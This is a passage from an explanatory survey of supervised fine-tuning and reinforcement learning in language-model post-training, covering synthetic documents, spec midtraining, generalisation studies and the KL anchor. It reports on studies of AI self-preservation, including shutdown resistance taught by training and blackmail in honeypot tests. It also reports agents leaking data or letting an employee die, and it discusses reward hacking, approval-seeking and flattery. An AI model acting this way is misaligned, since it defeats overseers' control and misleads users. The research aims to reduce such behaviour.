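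Kutasov and colleagues report that training on well-behaved responses reduced misalignment more when the training prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting. It also fits the persona explanation, because behaving well despite a ruthless instruction is better evidence of good character than behaving well on request.

### Documents and stories

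Developers can also describe good character to a model directly. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many articles, stories, podcast transcripts and similar texts, and developers train on them as they would on pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model this way, then on a small amount of ordinary chat data. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories about well-behaved AIs that did not include blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Training on a large collection of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later RL.

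To compare documents with chat data, the researchers turned each document into the answer to a suitable question and trained separate models on the resulting chats. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. Their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model has already learned to absorb facts from documents, whereas unfamiliar facts in a chat may train it to make things up, much as Schulman argued.

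Another advantage of stories is that a narrator can describe what a character is thinking. About 12,000 of the stories showed AIs with good "mental health", such as AIs that set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

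Stories about bad characters seem to affect models less. Vetter and colleagues traced the features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on prompts and responses derived from them did. One likely reason Anthropic's documents had more effect is that they were about AIs, and often about Claude by name, so the model could connect them with the assistant. It has no particular reason to connect a villain in a novel with the assistant. Even Anthropic's models made this connection imperfectly, since they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

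Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. Their tests cover only a few scenarios, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and another developer's models might respond differently. Their methods also wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

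### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues turned the combination of documents and demonstrations into a two-stage method. It starts from a model spec, a document in which developers set out how a model should behave and why. In the first stage, midtraining, the model trains on synthetic documents about the spec. In the second, it goes through ordinary SFT on demonstrations that follow the spec. The model is meant to learn from the documents which of the many possible rules the demonstrations illustrate.

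Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this in the cheese example. They wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese demonstrations. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the American spec took more pro-American positions on political questions. Midtraining without the cheese demonstrations had a weaker effect.

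The next test of the method used honeypots similar to Anthropic's, in which an AI agent handles a company's email and learns that it may be replaced. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges without tools. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
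|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68 | 54 |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Midtraining, then demonstrations | 5 | 7 |

Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, though this doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents used in the first stage. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning (up to 80,000), Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining. Both versions then scored close to zero on the test, so a harder test might still show a difference.

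Another experiment compared ways of writing the spec. With only five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding many detailed sub-rules lowered this to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules lowered it to 2%. The order was the same for Qwen3-32B, but the differences were much smaller.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, later tested two of the released Qwen3-32B models again. The midtrained one made misaligned choices in 4.3% of cases and the one trained only on demonstrations in 12.3%, which broadly confirms the advantage. But the average conceals a difference between the two scenarios. Midtraining eliminated the leaking of company data, which had been at 20%, while the rate at which the agent let an employee die rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

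Google DeepMind tried both midtraining and chat demonstrations on Gemini 3 Flash. Chat demonstrations based on a short list of good traits made the model behave better in tests unlike its training, including long conversations with a hostile user and tasks using tools. Midtraining was much harder to get right. For weeks it brought no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities. Early midtrained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Work at more than one company now supports training on good demonstrations, but the benefit of midtraining depends more on how developers do it.

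The model in the Gemini work also learned the wrong rule in a small, harmless case. To teach good judgement about when to act, the team wrote demonstrations in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each demonstration was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification on everything, even "What is 1+1?" The team now scans its synthetic data for patterns that appear too often across the whole set, since no one would notice them by reading examples one at a time.

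### Do the reasons do the work?

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested the central claim of *Teaching Claude Why* on a much simpler behaviour, where they could change one thing at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 150 school mathematics problems whose solutions ended with a boxed answer. They wanted to see whether the model would also box its answers to other kinds of prompt, such as a request for gift ideas. In some versions of the training data, every response began with the same sentence.

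| Opening sentence in training | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The model mostly boxed only its mathematics answers when it was trained on examples alone, but it boxed nearly everything when the reason was also stated. A response that begins by promising to box the answer naturally ends with a box. The rate was just as high, at 97.4%, when the researchers left the boxed answers out of the loss, so the model didn't need direct training on the box.

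The irrelevant sentence gives no reason for boxing, yet it produced about three fifths as much improvement as the stated reason. De la Fuente and Conmy have no firm explanation, though they suggest that this sentence may make any prompt look like an exercise that needs a formatted answer. Another possibility is that any fixed opening makes a reply about gifts resemble the mathematics solutions from training, which leads the model to box its answer. A researcher who compared only examples alone with examples plus a reason would have credited the reason with the whole gain of 84 percentage points.

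The experiments on Claude lack this control, which would require demonstrations with equally long reflections on something other than ethics. Some indirect evidence suggests that content mattered in those experiments, because the advice responses presumably had much the same form before their final rewriting and achieved very little. In the boxing experiment, the stated reason still beat the best irrelevant sentence by 32 points. But the sentence about boxing is hardly a reason, because it states the rule in general terms without explaining why anyone would follow it.

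Two further experiments used real reasons. In one, Qwen3.5-4B was trained on everyday advice that touched on animals. One set of responses recommended moving a harmless spider outdoors because it might be able to suffer, and another recommended this because it makes less mess. On new prompts, the model expressed more concern for animals after training on the first set. The score measured expressed concern, so this result shows that the model learned to give such reasons more widely, but it is weaker evidence about whether its recommendations changed.

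Explaining a value can help it carry over to new situations even when the value is bad. The other experiment taught the same model to resist being shut down. Training on the responses that argued most explicitly for the assistant's continued operation produced the strongest resistance in 36 new scenarios. In one of these, a university help-desk assistant kept recommending that the university leave it running during a system change, although the user had repeatedly asked only for a short note about an incident.

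## What can preferences and rewards teach that demonstrations cannot?

A demonstration shows one response that a teacher was willing to write. It doesn't show which other responses would have been just as good, or which tempting ones would have been wrong. Comparisons between responses and scores for a model's own attempts supply some of that missing information.

### What InstructGPT's contractors preferred

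To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the usual order of training in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts and comparisons for 33,207. For each comparison prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, most of them from SFT versions of the model. Ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors supplied at least 199,000 pairs.

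These rankings trained a reward model, which gives any response a single score. If $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. A response that scores two points higher than another has, according to the reward model, an 88% chance of being the preferred one. OpenAI then used RL to make the SFT model write responses with high scores. This stage used 31,144 prompts and needed no further human labels.

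Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the final model's response to that of an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from the training prompts rather than the comparisons. Contractors had written 89% of the SFT prompts, whereas customers had written 80% of the comparison prompts and all of the RL prompts. The test prompts also came from customers, so the final model had trained on many more prompts like those in the test.

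Likelihood and quality can diverge even during SFT. After one pass through the demonstrations, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, which is normally a reason to stop. OpenAI trained for 16 passes because both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings kept improving. It chose its final SFT model by reward model score instead of loss.

Both measures can be right. For example, suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, and contractors write each one half the time. A model that gives each a probability of 50% has an expected loss of 0.69. A model that gives one 99% and the other 1% has an expected loss of 2.31, although it serves users just as well. Extra passes make a model assign more probability to particular wordings, which greatly increases the loss when a different contractor chose different words.

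In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI described the whole training procedure as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. On this view, comparisons mostly taught the model which of its possible answers to give.

### SFT written as reinforcement learning

RL raises a model's expected reward on responses it writes itself. For one prompt $x$, the gradient of that expected reward is

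$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. SFT follows the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the demonstrated response. Multiplying and dividing by the model's own probability turns this into the same form:

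$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

SFT is therefore RL with an unusual reward. The reward for the demonstrated response is one divided by its current probability, and the reward for every other response is zero. Jiang and colleagues credit this observation to Wu and colleagues, who used it to justify their reweighted loss.

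Dividing by the response's probability has a large effect on rare responses. If the model would write the demonstrated response once in a thousand attempts, the implied reward is 1,000, which exactly offsets the rarity. Ordinary RL with a reward of 1 would push towards that response a thousandth as hard, and in practice might never sample it. This is the main strength of demonstrations, and it explains how DeepSeek's student models could learn a way of working that RL alone had not found.

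*GFT* (Gan, Pan et al., 2026) attributes unstable training to the same factor, which grows without limit as the probability falls. But SFT trains on the demonstration without needing the model to sample it, so the factor cancels and the gradient with respect to each token's score remains bounded.

The more serious limitation is that the implied reward is zero for every response except the demonstrated one. The table uses the question about Australia's capital again and treats each whole response as a single item with its own score. The last two columns show how much that score changes after one full gradient step, under SFT on the first response and under RL with a reward of 1 for any correct answer.

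| Response | Probability | Correct | Change under SFT | Change under RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra." (demonstrated) | 0.20 | yes | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.30 | yes | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| "It's Sydney." | 0.40 | no | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| "It's Melbourne." | 0.10 | no | −0.10 | −0.05 |

SFT lowers the probability of the second correct answer along with the wrong ones, while RL raises the probability of both correct answers and lowers that of both wrong ones. RL's updates are smaller, but they distinguish a different good answer from a mistake. A comparison can do this too, since a contractor who prefers "The capital is Canberra." to "It's Sydney." identifies a specific error the model was likely to make, which no demonstration does.

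Gan and colleagues tested how much this kind of contrast helps in mathematics. For each problem they collected eight responses, of which one was an expert solution, three came from a larger model and four came from the model in training. Training encouraged responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it, more strongly the further the score was from the average. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 59.1% before training, 67.2% after SFT, 73.3% after RL and 77.3% after training on these groups. Adding the larger model's solutions to the SFT data raised the SFT score only to 69.6%, so the extra solutions explain little of the gain. But the group method also limits how strongly training pushes on improbable tokens. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 44.8% on the same problems, below the 46.5% for SFT.

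### Training on a model's own successes

SFT is most similar to RL when the demonstrations are the model's own correct responses. This is called rejection sampling, and DeepSeek used it to produce its 800,000 examples. In the table, the model is right half the time. If developers sample many responses and keep the correct ones, 40% of the kept responses will be "It's Canberra." and 60% will be "The capital is Canberra." The average SFT step on them changes the four scores by +0.20, +0.30, −0.40 and −0.10, twice the changes in the RL column.

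The same holds for any reward that is either 1 or 0. If $s$ is the model's success rate on the prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = s \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, r = 1\big]$$

since failed attempts contribute zero to the left side. The left side is the update of REINFORCE, the simplest RL method of this kind, and the right side is $s$ times the SFT update on successful responses. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, state this as a formal result. They extend it to mixtures that include successes from earlier versions of the model, which then need extra weights to correct for who wrote them.

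The match is exact only at the start of training, because the model then changes and is no longer the one that wrote the responses, while RL keeps collecting new ones. Developers also often keep just one success per prompt, so a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts counts as much as one it always solves. RL would give the harder problem a hundredth of the weight. With either method, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

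Corrêa and colleagues used repeated rejection sampling to improve Qwen3 4B at planning. The model attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A program checked the plans, and SFT on the valid ones produced the next version of the model, so all the training solutions came from the model itself. After five rounds, the number of solved tasks had roughly tripled in two domains and grown fivefold with the rovers. The later versions also found longer plans, up to about 35 steps with the blocks instead of about 20. Each version was tested on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so the results are weaker evidence of improvement on new tasks.

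This equivalence matters for safety because SFT can optimize for an implicit reward. People share a model's useful or impressive answers online, and the next model trains on them. Corrêa and colleagues point out that this selection acts like a reward function that developers did not design and can't easily inspect. If users mostly share answers that flatter them, later models could learn to flatter, even though every stage of training looks like ordinary imitation.

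### Twenty answers or twenty-one

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that adding more demonstrations can completely fail to make up for how little information demonstrations provide about the alternatives, even when the teacher never makes a mistake.

In one case of their theorem, a question has 40 possible answers, and the teacher always gives the same one. The student considers two rules about which answers are right. The first rule accepts 20 answers, and the second, which is the true one, accepts 21. The teacher's answer is the only one that both accept. The student has one policy for each rule, which picks among the answers that rule accepts with equal probability.

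The teacher's answer has a probability of 1/20 under the first policy and 1/21 under the second, so every demonstration slightly favours the first. After 100 demonstrations, the first policy's likelihood is about 130 times that of the second. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the first policy, which picks one of 20 answers at random. Only one of those answers is right, so the student is correct 5% of the time. More demonstrations only increase the wrong policy's advantage in likelihood. With longer lists, the student's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

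A student would be right every time if it could use a policy that always gives the teacher's answer. The theorem depends on excluding that policy, so it is another case of a student that can't represent its teacher. But adding more policies creates a different problem. If the student may use any distribution over the answers a rule accepts, it can fit every training prompt perfectly under several rules, and maximizing likelihood then doesn't determine how it should answer new prompts. Joshi and colleagues show that accuracy on such prompts can also be close to zero.

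Real language models are less rigid than the first student, because they could easily learn to repeat one answer, and less free than the second, because their shared parameters carry habits from one prompt to another. Maximizing likelihood also works well in theory when the teacher's policy belongs to a small set of candidates, as Foster and colleagues assumed. Joshi and colleagues avoid that assumption because it requires a model of how particular people write. They assume only that the true rule for what counts as correct belongs to a known, finite set.

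Under that assumption, their alternative to maximum likelihood does much better. It gives every rule a starting weight of 1 and handles each prompt in three steps.

1. The student gives the answer that has the most weight behind it, adding up all the rules that accept it.
2. It then sees the teacher's answer and discards every rule that rejects it.
3. Among the remaining rules, it doubles the weight of those that would have rejected the student's own answer.

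In the example with 40 answers, both rules accept the teacher's answer and only one accepts each of the others, so the student is right from the first prompt. In general, the total weight never grows, while each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. The student can therefore make at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes with $N$ rules, or nine with 1,000 rules, even though it never finds out which of its answers were wrong.

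No one could keep such a list for a language model, because each setting of its billions of parameters might define a different rule. The result is still informative about SFT because it shows that the demonstrations were good enough and the likelihood objective used them poorly. The successful student looks for an answer that is safe under every plausible rule, whereas maximum likelihood selects the policy that best predicts the teacher.

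### What one right-or-wrong answer can settle

Sometimes the limitation comes from the demonstrations themselves. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with feedback on whether a proposed answer is right, and gives an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. Under all but one of the rules the student considers, A is always acceptable, and so is either B or C, depending on the prompt. Under the remaining rule, B and C are always acceptable and A never is.

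If a student can try A once and is told whether it was right, it knows how to answer every later prompt. It can always answer A if A was right, and always answer B if not. A student with only demonstrations may not learn this. If the teacher never uses A, the demonstrations are a mixture of B and C, which fits both kinds of rule. The student then has no safe answer to a new prompt, because A is always wrong under one kind of rule, and under the other the student can't tell whether B or C is acceptable. No number of demonstrations is guaranteed to be enough, because the student can't distinguish a teacher who happens never to use A from a rule that forbids it.

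Even where demonstrations are sufficient, they can be an inefficient way to learn. If a prompt has at most $\ell$ acceptable answers, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can grow as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, while the amount of right-or-wrong feedback needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. With three acceptable answers, halving the error could take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as much feedback. Researchers constructed these worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be much easier.

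A fallible teacher also increases the number of demonstrations a student needs. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad response, and the teacher picks the good one 52% of the time. A student that has to commit to one response must find out which is slightly more common, which takes thousands of examples. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a student avoids this problem if it can give two responses and is judged by the better one. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far it may fall short of the teacher. But someone still has to choose between the two responses, and comparisons and rewards provide that kind of judgement.

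### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The theory shows what demonstrations can leave out, but not how much this matters for real models. In the best-known experiment on this question, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed a rule.

The first task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards in a calculation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The second task was to find a route through city streets. The model gave directions such as "north" and "southwest" in training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time. The table shows the percentage success rate under the new rule, counted per step for navigation.

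| Task | Before further training | After more RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT almost destroyed an ability the model started with. Chu and colleagues still used some SFT before RL, because without it the model's answers had no stable format.

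Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban and looked for its cause. Success on the new rules usually rose a little early in training. With more training, it fell to almost zero in all but one case, as the models stopped following the rule in the prompt.

To see what the models were doing instead, the researchers gave them the new instructions but scored them by the old ones. For example, a Sokoban prompt might ask for the numbers 1 to 4 while the program accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". The models did nearly as well as in ordinary tests. They could still play the game, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. This differs from memorising as Chu and colleagues define it, which is producing near-exact copies of training examples. As with the assistant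 that preferred cream cheese, two rules fitted the data equally well, "follow the stated mapping" and "jacks count as 10", and the models learned the second.

The remedy was to vary the instructions. In the new Sokoban data, each example used four random words for the four directions and explained what they meant. Models trained on these data did much better with unfamiliar instructions and lost little on the original task. For harder puzzles, with larger grids or a second box, the demonstrations also had to include the reasoning as well as the move. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these two games.

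That answers the claim that likelihood training can't generalise, but leaves RL with two advantages. First, Chu and colleagues' RL also trained on a single fixed rule and did not collapse. RL reinforces responses the model already gives, so it is probably less likely to overwrite the habit of reading instructions. Second, the demonstrations of reasoning came from a Qwen model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same games, so SFT was passing on what RL had found.

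Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether earlier comparisons had given SFT enough data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 tasks in other fields. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. But RL had used eight attempts at every problem, so the researchers built larger SFT datasets to match.

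| What the SFT data matched | Responses | Result on other fields, compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | about 15,000 | clearly worse |
| Correct attempts in RL | about 39,000 | slightly worse |
| All attempts in RL, right and wrong | about 138,000 | about equal |

SFT also worked better with solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model than with those from a larger model, and it worked best with a mixture of the two. With 138,000 responses, 90% of them from the RL-trained model, SFT did better than RL. A separate check suggested that the extra computation was not the reason. Larger datasets contained more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often in other fields. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, likewise tries to narrow the gap between SFT and RL by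 filtering the SFT data.

Adding about 98,000 failed attempts helped, even though Xie and colleagues found that removing failures greatly improved SFT. Hou and colleagues suggest that an attempt with a wrong final answer still contains sound steps. They also measured performance in other fields, while Xie and colleagues measured how well a student acquired its teachers' own skills.

Some of the difference between RL and SFT may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on the larger model's solutions 1.1%. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1%, so many answers were probably in a form the scoring program could not read.

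The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises is therefore too strong. SFT on narrow, repetitive data generalises badly, but good data can largely fix this. However, a developer has to know in advance what to vary, and the best data in both replies came from models that had already been trained with RL. For a task that no existing model does well, such data may not exist.

### Learning to please the grader

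Rewards can teach conduct as well as skill. But a program can't check a response for kindness or good judgement the way it can check arithmetic, so a person or another model has to score it. RL then trains the model to produce whatever the scorer rates highly.

Suppose the grader in the example about Australia accepts "It's Sydney." by mistake. The four changes under RL become +0.02, +0.03, +0.04 and −0.09. The wrong answer now gains more than either correct one because it was already the most probable. Faulty demonstrations also do harm, but developers can read them before training starts. In RL, the model generates the responses that exploit a grading mistake during training, and these may include ones that no one thought to look for.

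The contractors who graded InstructGPT's outputs agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. A reward model correctly predicted the preferences of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as contractors agreed with one another. But people can make the same mistakes, as when crowd workers gave high ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT for answers that were well organised but wrong. A reward model trained on such ratings would pass this preference on to the language model.

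In principle, RL could also teach a model to seek the grader's approval in general. A model that aims for a high score earns the same reward as one that aims for what its developers want, provided both give the same responses.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, good behaviour in training can't show whether a model is trying to score well or to do what the developers want. The two motives lead to different behaviour only when the grader rewards something else, or when the model believes that no one is grading it. Training on demonstrations alone doesn't create this risk in the same way, because the model learns to imitate a teacher rather than to raise a score.

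## How does supervised fine-tuning steady the training that follows?

RL can reinforce only responses that the model sometimes writes, so its results depend heavily on the starting model, which is usually an SFT model. In preference training, a frozen copy of the SFT model often also serves as the reference policy, which limits how far the new model can move from it.

### Making success frequent enough to learn from

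DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, an RL method that compares a model's responses to the same question with one another. If a group of $G$ responses earns the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each group held 16 responses. If one is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others has −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

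If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This chance is 1.6% for a success rate of 0.1% and 97% for a rate of 20%. Each of DeepSeek's training steps covered 32 questions, so the model would have a correct answer to learn from on about one question every two steps at the lower rate, and on about 31 questions every step at the higher rate.

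SFT can raise the success rate by showing the model how to solve the problems. It can also teach the model to put its answer where the grading program checks, since a correct answer that the program can't find counts as a failure.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared RL on logic puzzles with and without SFT beforehand. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model reached 15.0% with RL alone and 53.3% with SFT first, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 2.8% and 13.1%. The SFT demonstrations were correct solutions from a Qwen3 model that had already been through post-training, so they may have taught new methods as well as a usable format.

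Some developers use SFT before RL only where the base model needs it. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on four kinds of task in turn. It applied RL directly for mathematics and instruction-following, which the base model could already do to some extent. Web search and online shopping required the model to call software tools in a fixed format it had never learned, so training on these tasks began with SFT on successful examples. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also recommends SFT first, and suggests giving partial credit if the reward is still zero afterwards.

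### DeepSeek with and without an SFT start

DeepSeek's R1-Zero did well without SFT because its base model already succeeded fairly often, solving 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems before RL. If every problem were equally hard, a group of 16 attempts at that rate would include at least one success 93% of the time. After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems.

DeepSeek deliberately trained R1-Zero without SFT. It expected human-written solutions to narrow the model's search, partly because people seldom write down how they checked their work or changed their minds. But R1-Zero was not a clean test of whether a model can learn to reason without examples. Its base model had 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also found many answers generated by OpenAI's models among the web pages in the pretraining data.

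R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So for R1, DeepSeek made a set of demonstrations, often called cold-start data, to use before RL.

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems.
2. Filters kept the solutions that were correct and readable, and removed those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
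4. A language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek says the result was thousands of examples, fewer than the 100,000 or more that Lambert describes. The table shows how scores changed from stage to stage, in per cent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a fixed baseline model.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
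|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Instruction-following | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The first SFT stage passed on much of what R1-Zero had learned through RL, raising the base model's AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 59.0%. The model still scored below R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. SFT also raised instruction-following far above R1-Zero's level, and the RL stage after it added only 0.3 points. That stage rewarded correct answers, a set format and a consistent language, so it provided little training signal for following other instructions.

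The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. The SFT start may be part of the reason, but DeepSeek also added a reward for reasoning in a single language, which it found slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek says it made the cold-start data mainly to improve the product. Users preferred reasoning in the first person, so R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no first-person pronoun. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much. It says that it engineered the style deliberately and that the style doesn't indicate human-like intelligence.

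### The SFT model as an anchor

Rewards in preference training usually come from a reward model, which can be wrong. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model. For a prompt $x$, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

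where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the solution, we can solve it for the reward and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$ and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

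The solution multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the SFT model almost never writes the best one. The table shows the probabilities that training would produce at different penalty strengths.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
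| After training, β = 1 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| After training, β = 0.25 | 0.3% | 12% | 88% |

With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1, the best response becomes about 12 times as probable but is still rare. A rare response needs a reward higher by $\beta \log 1000$, or about 6.9 points when $\beta$ is 1, to become as probable as a response that the SFT model, the reference policy, produces 1,000 times as often. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its reward.

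Suppose the reward model is mistaken, and the response with a reward of 3 is worthless text. The calculation is the same. A strong penalty keeps the worthless text at 1%, while a weak one lets it dominate the policy's output. The penalty depends only on how the policy's probabilities compare with the reference policy's, not on whether a response is excellent or an exploit. So it limits improvement as well as the damage from a faulty reward model.

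High scores for responses the SFT model rarely writes are suspect, because people usually compare responses from that model, so the reward model is trained on few others. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, likewise warn that without a penalty, a policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

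Developers who want more improvement can weaken the penalty or improve the anchor. If SFT had given the three responses probabilities of 54%, 36% and 10%, training with a penalty strength of 1 would raise the best response to 57% instead of 1%. A modest number of demonstrations of a rare but excellent kind of response can therefore greatly affect the final model. Demonstrations of a rare bad response can have the same effect if the reward model scores it highly. The anchor also helps explain why opinions learned in SFT can persist through preference training.

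DeepSeek used a much looser anchor for R1. It set the penalty coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps, because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps of reasoning training. Each replacement loosens the anchor further. If training reached its exact solution each time, two rounds with a coefficient of 1 would give the same result as one round with a coefficient of 0.5.

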